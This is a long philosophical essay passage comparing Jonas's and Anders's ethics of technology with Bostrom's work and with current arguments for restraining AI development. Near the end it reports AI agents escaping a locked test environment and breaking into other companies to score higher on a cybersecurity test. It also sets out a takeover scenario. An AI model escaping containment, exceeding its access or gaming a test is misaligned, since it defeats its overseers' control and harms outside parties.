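Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, forbids far more than Jonas's rule does. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who followed maximin could never fly from New York to Chicago for a better job, because the plane might crash. Jonas would let her fly, since she may risk her own life and a crash would not endanger humanity as a whole.

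Suppose that a technology would save 100 million lives but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected loss is 8 billion × 1/1,000, or 8 million lives, so going ahead has the higher expected value. If Bostrom's 10^16 possible future lives count too, the expected loss is 10^16 × 1/1,000, or 10^13 lives. That is a hundred thousand times the benefit, so refusing has the higher expected value.

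Maximin requires refusal in both cases, because extinction is worse than 100 million deaths. Jonas would also refuse in both, because he explicitly denied that a statesman may save a nation by means that could annihilate humanity, and 100 million people is more than the population of Germany.

Anyone who uses expected value therefore has to decide whose lives count. If only living people count, the technology is acceptable as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1 in 80. If 10^16 future people count too, the limit drops to 1 in 100 million. A limit that low is nearly a ban, so Jonas and someone who counts future lives will agree on most proposals of this kind.

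Jonas's rule and expected value reasoning lead to different decisions when the benefits also lie in the distant future. A technology might save nobody now but allow one percent more people to live over the next billion years, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. The gain would be about 10^14 lives, ten times the expected loss, so going ahead has the higher expected value. Jonas would refuse, because this is a gamble for a supreme good.

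A common objection to using expected value is that extinction happens only once. An insurance company can rely on averages because it sells thousands of policies, but humanity would have no later chance to make up for its own extinction. Beckstead nevertheless defends maximising expected value in single gambles with low probabilities and high stakes in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, which Jonas would accept despite rejecting the method.

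Small risks add up across technologies just as they do across years. A civilisation that accepted a hundred independent technologies like the one in the first example would run almost a 10 percent risk of extinction, since 1 − 0.999^100 is about 0.095. Someone who counts only living people might still think this worthwhile, because the technologies would save ten billion lives in total. This implication is a good reason to count future people as well.

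### When refusing is dangerous too

In these examples, refusing a technology carries no risk of extinction. The results change if refusing the first technology carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of extinction, perhaps because the technology protects against some natural danger.

| Rule | Only proceeding risks extinction (1 in 1,000) | Abstaining risks it too (2 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, living people only | Proceed | Proceed |
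| Expected value, with 10^16 future lives | Refuse | Proceed |
| Maximin | Refuse | No preference |
| Jonas's axiom, taken literally | Refuse | Both forbidden |
| Jonas's axiom, with his exception extended | Refuse | Proceed |

Expected value now favours proceeding, whether or not future people count. If only living people count, the expected loss is 16 million lives from abstaining and 8 million from proceeding, and abstaining also leaves the 100 million to die. If future people are included, the expected loss is 2 × 10^13 lives from abstaining and 10^13 from proceeding.

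Maximin can't decide between the two options because extinction is the worst outcome of both. Bostrom rejects maximin on more general grounds. He says it would require people to start "partying as if there were no tomorrow", because some risk of extinction remains whatever they do, and maximin therefore favours whatever is best if the end is already near.

Taken literally, Jonas's axiom forbids both options. He cannot reply that abstaining is not an action, because he said that it was. He could extend the exception he made for statesmen, which allows people to risk losing everything to save what they cannot do without. He was thinking of nations there, but if humanity is in danger either way, saving it is surely the clearest case of averting a supreme evil. This is the most sensible reading, because a rule for preserving humanity should not lead people to double its chance of extinction.

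The extension creates a problem for Jonas because it requires people to compare a 1 in 1,000 risk with a 2 in 1,000 risk, although he said that nobody could weigh the danger of an infinite loss. If the loss is literally infinite, multiplying it by either probability gives an infinite expected loss, so the smaller risk is no better than the larger one. To prefer the smaller risk, he would have to compare the probabilities alone.

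That would bring Jonas close to Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb, whereas Jonas regarded his axiom as unconditional. Bostrom, unlike Jonas, also counts permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe. Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future think even maxipok is too narrow. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

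Giving the bad prognosis priority over the good one does not settle a choice between two bad prognoses. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. They thought misuse might well be the greater danger, because very large impacts are so rare. Building the system and going without it could each lead to disaster, so people have to estimate which disaster is more likely.

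### The precautionary principle

Many commentators connect Jonas's rule with the precautionary principle, a family of legal and policy rules that allow or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain. Dinneen calls it "generally accepted" that Jonas laid the principle's theoretical foundation, though he notes that Jonas never explicitly mentioned the principle. According to Bertrand Guillaume, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson went further and, in the preface to a collection on Jonas, credited him with formulating the principle.

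The dates count against the claim that Jonas's book was the source of the precautionary principle. West German officials developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, literally a principle of taking care beforehand, in the early 1970s. A federal law of 1974 on air pollution and noise required the operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful effects, and the government's environmental report of 1976 presented precaution as a general principle of policy. Jonas published his book three years later. It may have given lawyers and politicians a philosophical defence of a principle they already had.

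The precautionary principle spread through international agreements on the North Sea in the 1980s. Its most widely quoted version is in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed the same year, made precaution a basis of their common environmental policy.

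The Rio version is broader than Jonas's rule because it covers threats to a river or fishery as well as threats to humanity. It is also much weaker, since it rules out one excuse for delay but does not require governments to take any particular action, and it mentions only cost-effective measures. Carter and Peterson examine precaution as a rule that would make certain actions rationally mandatory. They find no standard version of it and call the European Union's wording unhelpfully vague.

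Guillaume gives several reasons for distinguishing Jonas's position from the legal principle. Jonas wrote of *Vorsicht*, the ordinary German word for caution, rather than *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The legal principle is for managing risk in particular contexts, and lawmakers moderate it with economic considerations, whereas Jonas stated an absolute obligation to the future. Measures under the legal principle are also provisional, so that authorities can adjust them as scientists learn more, but Jonas believed that the uncertainty would never go away. Guillaume prefers Jonas on this point and thinks the legal principle is too weak for the dangers it is meant to address.

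He is right about the difference, but the provisional approach is better. Research sometimes shows that a feared disaster cannot happen, and people should then be able to lift the ban. Jonas's axiom allows this if they read it as a ban only on credible threats.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that they lead to paralysis, because every option carries some risk and a strict rule against risk therefore forbids action, inaction and everything in between. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until somebody proves it safe protects some patients from side effects and leaves others to die of their disease. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice vivid risks and ignore the rest. A method that begins with fear is particularly prone to that mistake.

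His objection does not affect the Rio version, which requires very little. It rarely affects Jonas's rule either, since hardly any drug threatens all of humanity, and people may still weigh ordinary risks against one another. The rule could cause paralysis only when both options could end humanity, and the extended exception covers that case. Sunstein himself accepted a narrow principle against catastrophe. He thought it could make sense for regulators to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome when that outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities.

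### Which threats are credible

Jonas was not consistent about how likely a disaster has to be to take priority. In one passage he gives priority to serious and sufficiently well-founded possibilities, which he distinguishes from pessimistic fantasies. A few pages later he calls *mere* possibilities of this kind unacceptable risks, which no opposite possibility can make more acceptable. The later wording would forbid almost everything, because nobody can prove, for example, that a new variety of wheat won't somehow kill everyone. So the earlier wording must be the one to follow, although Jonas did not explain how to tell a well-founded possibility from a fantasy.

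The builders of the first atomic bomb had to make such a judgement. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not, because the heated air would lose energy faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it. Under Jonas's rule, work on the bomb should arguably have stopped when Teller raised the danger, and could have resumed once other physicists had checked Bethe's calculation, though Jonas would have had other objections to the bomb.

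Bostrom reports an argument by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg that when scientists give a catastrophe a tiny probability, most of the danger may come from the chance that their analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the probability at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed, in which case the true probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate.

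Expert calculations are sometimes wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one isotope of lithium would behave. A low estimate of a risk is therefore not enough to show that the threat is far-fetched. A better test would be whether anyone can describe how the disaster would happen, and whether independent specialists can find a mistake in that description.

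Far-fetched scenarios are also a problem for expected value reasoning, because a large enough imaginary stake can outweigh any improbability. Bostrom made this point in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal calculates the expected value and hands it over. He would have kept his wallet if he had ignored stories with no evidence behind them, as Jonas's earlier wording allows.

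### The people a refusal would leave to die

The 100 million people whom the technology would save are still a problem for Jonas. He spoke of giving up what goes beyond necessity, but these people would lose their lives. His rule is easier to defend if people postpone the technology instead of rejecting it for ever. If ten years of research could cut the risk of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the delay would save an expected 9 × 10^12 future lives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay, however, harms people who are ill or hungry now, and they may fairly ask why they should suffer for everyone else's safety.

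Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), proposed a restricted version that takes such costs into account, with conditions borrowed from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. People should concentrate on the worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and might face unacceptable results from the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. This excludes far-fetched threats and explains why people should not follow maximin when booking a flight to Chicago.

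The technology in the example fails two of these conditions, because its risk is known and we should care a lot about 100 million lives. Gardiner's principle therefore gives no reason to refuse it. The principle would apply to a slightly more convenient hairspray propellant that, for all chemists knew, might make the planet uninhabitable. Jonas would reject both, but his case against the propellant is far stronger.

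*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's conditions don't capture people's intuitions about being careful. It offers instead a few practices from navigation, and denies that anyone can rank them as weaker or stronger. This has some merit, because a captain who slows down in fog and one who carries spare fuel are careful in different ways. But a government considering a particular danger still has to decide how much weight to give the worst case, and a variety of good practices will not settle that.

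Lara Buchak addresses that question in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), arguing that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. On this view, a person may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when she knows the odds, which could justify refusing the technology where Gardiner's conditions do not. But if she counts only living people, she would refuse only if she weighted extinction as if it were more than twelve times as likely as it is. With the same weighting, she would accept the technology if the risk were one in a million, whereas Jonas would still refuse it if the forecast were credible.

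## Who may impose restraint on technology

A rule against gambling with humanity has no effect unless someone enforces it, and people who expect to gain from the gamble will resist. Jonas thought government should enforce it, because technological power is collective and only another collective power, ultimately political power, can restrain it. Anders thought that giving more authority to those at the top would leave everyone else even less able to take responsibility for what they did.

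### Which system could ask for sacrifice

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas assumed that humanity was heading for an ecological catastrophe and that rich societies would have to consume less. He asked whether capitalism or Marxism could better meet this danger. Loehr (2024), in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann*, reports that Jonas at first sight thought socialism better suited because it was closer to renunciation. According to Coronel Tarancón, his reasons were that a planned economy can waste less by producing for need instead of profit, that its government can impose unpopular measures, and that people accept hardship more readily when everyone shares it. A defence of the market economy published by Via Regia mentions another reason, the socialists' claim to have made individual and collective interests identical.

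These were advantages in principle. Jonas also considered the difficulties real communist states would have in practice, and he knew that Marxists had embraced industry as eagerly as capitalists. But he was hardly more hopeful about liberal democracy. According to Dinneen, he complained that the liberal state protects people's rights and asks little of them in return. In a late interview, *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (Jonas, 1994), he added that voters care more about their jobs and incomes over the next few years than about the future of the planet.

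Jonas considered whether people might one day need a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and whether its rulers would have to deceive the public. His model was the noble lie in Plato's *Republic*, where rulers tell citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into their souls, so that they accept their places in society. Jonas's rulers might promise a utopia to make people enthusiastic about austerity, though their real motive would be fear of disaster. He called this a dangerous game and hoped it would be unnecessary, because "perhaps the grim truth can also inspire".

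Dinneen cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari's objection that the noble lie contradicts itself, since it uses coercion to produce a responsibility that ought to come from freedom. The objection is serious because it relies on Jonas's own standard. He wanted to preserve beings who can answer for what they do, and citizens cannot answer for a policy if their rulers lie about its purpose. The lie would also last as long as the danger, which Jonas expected to continue indefinitely, whereas a brief deception in a crisis might do little lasting damage.

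### Against Bloch's utopia

Jonas's title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, was a reply to *The Principle of Hope*, a three-volume work by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch (1885–1977). Bloch believed that human beings are not yet what they could be, and that they would become so in a classless society, where technology would free them from drudgery.

Jonas's first objection to Bloch's utopia was that the Earth could not support it. The utopia needed abundance for everyone, and Jonas argued that even an unlimited source of energy would not provide this, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. A rough calculation supports him on endless growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 from the Sun. If energy use grew by two percent a year, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 440 years, and the planet would be far too hot long before then. But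 Bloch could have accepted a society that became comfortable and then stopped growing.

Jonas also doubted that people would enjoy such a life. If nobody depended on their work, they would have only hobbies, and he thought they would lose their dignity as well as the drudgery. This underestimates hobbies, because many people raise children, play music or nurse sick relatives without pay, and these activities don't become pointless once the bills are paid.

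Jonas disagreed with Bloch most deeply about human nature. In a passage that Coronel Tarancón quotes, Jonas wrote that the authentic human being has always existed, noble and base, happy and tormented, and that anyone who tried to remove this ambiguity would also remove human freedom. If so, earlier generations were not mere preparation for better ones. In *Laudatio*, a speech in Jonas's honour, Spaemann (1987) argued that technocrats and radical revolutionaries had shared the assumption that growth could continue without limit and abolish scarcity. Jonas was therefore criticising Western industrial society as much as Marxism.

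### Warning or recommendation

The political scientist Kerry Whiteside concluded in *Precautionary Politics* (2006) that Jonas's reasoning leads to eco-authoritarianism, dictatorial rule for the sake of the environment. Most people find ecology hard to understand and do not want to consume less, so on Jonas's premises experts and rulers would have to decide for them. Whiteside also accused Jonas of comparing actual democracies with an idealised communism.

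Dinneen answers that Jonas did discuss the failings of actual communist states, and that his passages on tyranny apply the heuristic of fear. On this reading, Jonas described a future dictatorship so that people would recoil from it and restrain themselves while they still could. Jonas said something similar when he accepted the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1987. Replying to Spaemann at the ceremony, he complained that readers had mistaken his warning about tyranny for a recommendation. He had meant that people must not let an extreme emergency arise, because it would leave no time for democratic procedures.

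Jonas's explanation is credible, but the book is more than a warning. In it he wrote that the solution lay in restraint, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", so he was willing to accept compulsion. In the late interview he insisted that he had merely weighed the advantages of socialism. Yet he also said he had believed that planned economies had, in some respects, a better chance of protecting nature, and that he was greatly surprised when their pollution turned out to be worse. Someone who had praised them only to frighten his readers would have had no reason to be surprised. The fairest conclusion is that Jonas did not want a dictatorship, but sincerely thought it might work and preferred it to the ruin of humanity.

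By the time of the interview, he no longer thought it would work. He admitted he still did not understand why the communist states had failed so badly. Secrecy was probably one reason. In 1982 the East German government classified its environmental data, so citizens could not find out how polluted their air was or complain about it. The state also owned the factories it was supposed to regulate.

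China's one-child policy provides another test. The government began to introduce it in 1979, the year Jonas's book appeared, partly because scientists had forecast disastrous overpopulation. Officials forced women to have abortions, and in 1983 alone doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them under pressure. Yet the birth rate had already fallen by more than half during the 1970s, under a milder though often coercive policy. A tyranny may begin with the right insights but has few ways to discover when they are no longer right. China's government was acting on the best forecast it had, but nobody could safely tell it that the forecast was wrong or the remedy excessive.

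Coronel Tarancón considers the choice between democracy and survival a false dilemma. He believes that citizens will accept harsh measures if they trust scientists, just as a patient with gangrene agrees to lose a foot if he trusts the surgeon. He notes that during the Covid pandemic people tolerated state intervention better where they thought the scientific advice was honest. He therefore defends strong democratic authority. Its power would make a catastrophe probable, he says, but without it one is guaranteed. "Guaranteed" is too strong for any forecast of this kind. The analogy is also imperfect, because the patient is deciding about his own foot, while a government that closes a coal mine is often deciding about other people's jobs.

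In the interview Jonas admitted he was perplexed, which he thought was the honest position for a philosopher. He said that a freely reached global agreement would be best, but that he could not see how to get one and saw no alternative. He closed by insisting on a duty not to give in to resignation, whether or not there was hope.

### Anders puts the burden on individuals

Anders rejected authoritarian rule as a remedy. According to Grelz, Anders thought it would widen the Promethean gap between people's work and their ability to picture its results, because they would make even fewer decisions of their own.

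Anders's imperative that people should own only things whose maxims they could adopt as their own was consistent with this distrust, because anyone can apply it without holding office. It easily rules out a hydrogen bomb, but it is much less useful for things with several uses. The same centrifuge, working in the same way, can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb.

Grelz also quotes a later version, from 1980, in which people should act so that their maxim could be that of the apparatus they belong to. The philosopher Konrad Liessmann, whom Grelz cites, says that machines have in effect taken over the "ought", so Anders was describing the rule that people in large organisations already obey, not recommending it. This is a better reading than taking the rule as advice, which would be terrible because it would tell an employee of a bomb factory to make the factory's purpose his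 own.

Many more people help to make nuclear weapons than own them. In a 1963 essay on a Hippocratic oath for scientists and workers, Anders discussed what he called a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to work because of what they were making, rather than over pay or conditions. Eighteen leading West German physicists had done something like this in April 1957, when their government wanted nuclear arms for its new army. They publicly declared that none of them would help to make, test or use such weapons. West Germany never built any, although it had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not.

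Refusal is less effective when an employer can replace the person who refuses. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and the project went on without him. Anders wanted to prevent nuclear war, and for that he needed many people to refuse together, even if a lone refusal like Rotblat's could at least keep one person's conscience clear.

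### Violence as self-defence

Anders had never had much faith in demonstrations. In a letter to Arendt quoted by Grelz, he called protest "the praying of today", meaning that it was a way of giving up on action. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, he drew a drastic conclusion. In the magazine *natur* that December, he mocked activists who gave flowers to policemen or fasted for peace, saying that fasting only made the faster hungry.

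Anders argued from self-defence. In his view, governments with nuclear weapons and companies with reactors were threatening everybody's life. He held that people under such a threat are in a state of emergency and may use force against those who threaten them if peaceful methods have failed. He insisted that this was counter-violence and that its only purpose was a world without violence. The argument provoked so many replies that the following year a publisher collected the debate in a book, *Gewalt – ja oder nein* ("Violence, Yes or No").

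It is easy to see why even Anders's friends would not follow him in defending violence. In July 1986 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, killed Karl Heinz Beckurts, a nuclear physicist and Siemens executive, and his driver with a roadside bomb. The murders did not close any reactors or remove any missiles. German law permits self-defence only against an attack that is under way or about to begin, and only with the force needed to stop it. Killing an executive because a reactor might one day fail meets neither condition. Violence also tends to discredit peaceful opponents of the same policy and gives the police a reason to watch them.

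Anders's own philosophy provides a further objection. He had denied that anyone is competent to decide about the end of the world, and an assassin makes that decision for everyone else. He had also called participants in the nuclear system "guiltlessly guilty", which supports persuading them rather than killing them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom considered the problem of enforcement in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

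Bostrom's main example is an imaginary past in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not prevent this by guarding uranium. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city and would be able to do it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crime by individuals, the world cannot reliably solve global problems, and people have very different motives. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. This threshold is far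 below extinction, so his hypothesis could justify coercion in cases that Jonas's axiom does not cover.

The remedy depends on who could cause the disaster.

| Source of danger | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of many individuals | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Preventive policing |
| A few powerful states | Weapons that reward striking first | Global governance |
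| Many people, each doing a little harm | A much more severe global warming | Global governance |

The last row resembles the gradual damage that worried Jonas. For the first row, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers. He ironically called the device a "freedom tag" and did not recommend introducing it. He said that the hypothesis gives a reason for such measures, but that other reasons might outweigh it, and he acknowledged that the measures could help a despot.

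In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars should not define the dangers that might justify extreme measures. They want much wider participation in deciding which risks are acceptable. Bostrom's hypothesis also predicts a black ball "at some point", so it is hard to see what evidence could refute it. A century without one would not, and a government could cite the hypothesis at any time.

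Another objection is that the remedy might itself be an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than earlier dictatorships, because it would have no foreign rivals and its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own. Suppose global surveillance cut the risk of extinction this century from 3 percent to 1 percent, but created a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so the total risk would rise to about 4 percent.

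### Emergencies that never end

Jonas's arguments about tyranny, Anders's about counter-violence and Bostrom's about surveillance all rest on a claim of emergency. A rule against putting humanity as a whole at stake invites such claims, because if nothing may outweigh the danger, neither may free speech or a fair trial. Whoever is entitled to declare that the danger exists gains enormous power. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning an emergency in which normal law can be suspended.

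A ban on a dangerous technology requires surveillance of everybody only if almost anybody could break it, and so far that is true of very few existential dangers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants but do not need to search private homes. Jonas's rule also limits how it may be enforced. It forbids staking the essence of humanity as well as its existence, and a permanent dictatorship would put that essence at risk.

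A greater difficulty is that emergency powers are tolerable mainly because they expire, while Anders's "time of the end" lasts unless catastrophe ends it. A government that took special powers because of the bomb could therefore keep them indefinitely. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that special powers for terrorist emergencies lapse every two months unless the legislature renewed them by a growing majority, first 60 percent, then 70 and finally 80. If the danger were permanent, this rule would force governments to rely on ordinary laws, which courts and voters can correct.

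In his 1987 speech, Jonas applied the same device to technology. He admitted that he knew little about constitutional law and passed on a suggestion from people who did. New technologies with possibly irreversible effects on later generations would be illegal until the legislature gave them special approval, after a long moratorium and by more than a simple majority. Coronel Tarancón mentions citizens' assemblies, selection by lot and the rotation of offices as further checks. These would make it harder for officials to keep power, although a randomly chosen assembly would still depend on experts to explain the danger.

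Jonas's proposal fits well with Ackerman's, because a large majority would have to agree before anyone ran a terrible risk, and again before a government kept extraordinary powers. It is much better than Jonas's idea of tyranny, and more practical than Anders's violence. But Jonas pointed out that it would apply only to new technologies and not to harm already under way. To address existing harm, he relied on public education by independent experts and on the shock of smaller disasters such as Chernobyl. The nuclear weapons that Anders wanted to abolish already exist, so a moratorium on new inventions would not remove them.

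## How closely these arguments match the case for caution about AI

AI is new enough that a moratorium like the one Jonas proposed could apply to its most dangerous forms. Since 2025, scientists, lawyers and employees of AI companies have called for similar restraints. Anders and Jonas died long before today's AI systems existed, but both wrote about the computers of the 1950s.

### The general and the electronic brain

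In *Über prometheische Scham* ("On Promethean Shame"), the first essay of his 1956 book, Anders used the example of General Douglas MacArthur to illustrate how people humiliate themselves before machines. According to Anders, MacArthur proposed measures early in the Korean War that could have started a third world war, and his superiors took the decision away from him. They wanted an objective answer and, Anders joked, only objects still counted as objective, so they gave the decision to an "electric brain" instead of making it themselves.

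The operators fed the machine data on the American and enemy economies. It could handle only quantities, so they entered deaths and ruined countries as profits or losses, and nobody asked it whether the war would be just. Within seconds it returned the answer that the war would be a bad deal. Anders granted that this result was very lucky, perhaps for all humanity. He still called the episode the most momentous defeat people had ever inflicted on themselves, because they had let a thing decide whether they should live. In his view they had given up their competence to decide, along with every question that calculation can't answer.

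The story is probably false as Anders told it. He gives no source in the passage and calls the affair an open secret. His timing is also imprecise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman's War* (2000) dates China's entry in force to late November 1950, five months after the war began, and MacArthur asked to blockade China and bomb its industry only after that. *Within Limits*, a history of the US Air Force in Korea, confirms that the Americans kept China off limits to bombing. President Truman settled the matter with his advisers, and in April 1951 he dismissed MacArthur for publicly opposing his policy. The usual accounts of the dismissal do not mention a computer. The Air Force did use an early computer, SEAC, for planning calculations from 1950, so Anders may have heard an exaggerated version of something real.

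MacArthur did go on to head an office machine company, as Anders says. In 1952 he became chairman of Remington Rand, which sold the UNIVAC computer. Anders suggested that MacArthur took the job to get revenge on the machines, and admitted that this part might be "philosophy fiction", but he gave no such warning about the rest. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* repeats the story and presents it as the moment when people began to outsource decisions about war, but the story doesn't support so large a claim.

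The story works better as a parable. The people in it hand over a decision because they trust a calculation more than their own judgement, not because they lose control of a machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar process on a much larger scale, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because it is always more efficient to let AI do the next piece of work.

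Most recent writers who apply Anders to AI focus on this deference and the shame that goes with it. The Political Theology Network essay describes people going blank in front of ChatGPT, or even a spell checker, and assuming that the software knows better. The blog Desperado Philosophy quotes Anders on a man whom a machine "half gives ... the creeps and half puts ... to shame", and says this describes people's encounters with generative AI. *Fear of AI is nothing new* connects Promethean shame with a February 2026 blog post in which Greg Knauss, who works in software, wrote about feeling obsolete. Fuchs applies Anders to social media and companies that profit from personal data, and Nosthoff and Maschewski apply him to the growing power of networked devices. These are sensible uses of his work, but none is mainly about human extinction. Public Discourse (2026) does bring in humanity's power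 to annihilate itself, but its example is nuclear weapons.

### Jonas's torpedo

Jonas approached machines by asking whether they have purposes. In 1953 he criticised cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded. Ten years earlier Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a goal, and had explained much of it by feedback. By their definition a homing torpedo has a purpose, since it steers towards a ship by repeatedly comparing its course with the ship's position and correcting the difference.

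Jonas answered that the torpedo only carries out the purpose of the people who built and fired it. Feedback also connects an animal's senses and movements, but an animal has needs, whereas nothing matters to a torpedo. Jonas reprinted the essay in *The Phenomenon of Life*, which Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines* presents as an alternative to the view of organisms as complicated molecular machinery.

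If Jonas was right, today's AI systems want nothing, because they have no metabolism and nothing is at stake for them. They could still do harm, just as a torpedo can sink a ship without wanting to. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, and they can worry about it while agreeing with Jonas that the machine feels no desire.

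### What the advocates of caution propose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most alarming case for caution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Companies make an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing out what it should do in each situation, and nobody can read from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, yet people now drink artificially sweetened soda. They expect a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to pursue something equally far from its makers' intentions. It would use the Earth's resources for that, and people would die because they were in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone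 from building such a system, with monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signers expect great benefits from more limited AI tools.

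Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to act. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats. They complain that existing laws deal with separate problems such as privacy and consumer safety. Even the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses outright, does not directly address extinction. Their argument depends on the legal status of the precautionary principle, which is disputed. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making the principle part of customary law.

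The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from inside the AI industry. Its signers urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools would slow development if that ever becomes necessary. A few days later the letter had 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

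A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The same month, OpenAI called for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) before training continues.

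### Where the arguments agree

| Argument | Anders or Jonas | Advocates of caution about AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction differs in kind from other disasters | Nobody would be left to recover or remember | Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors | Close |
| There is no second try | People learn from errors only if they survive them | The first failure with a superintelligence would be the last | Close |
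| The builder must prove safety | New technologies stay illegal until a legislature approves them | The *Statement*'s ban lasts until its conditions are met | Close for the *Statement*, weak for *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Momentum makes it hard to stop | Each step becomes a reason for the next | Each company fears that its rivals will not stop | Partial |
| Imagination fails | People cannot feel what they know | People cannot foresee how an AI system would defeat them | Mostly verbal |

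Anders, Jonas, and Yudkowsky and Soares all treat extinction as more than a very large number of deaths. The legal argument differs because a right to life belongs to people who exist, so it covers the deaths of eight billion people but not the loss of the generations that would have followed them. Jonas thought that loss was the more basic wrong.

The arguments are most alike in warning that people would not get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers usually learn by watching things fail, such as rockets and bridges. Engineers can also study weak AI systems this way, but a superintelligence will differ from those systems, and the first serious test of whether people can control it will come when it can already overpower them. Jonas made the same argument about technology in general, without the detail.

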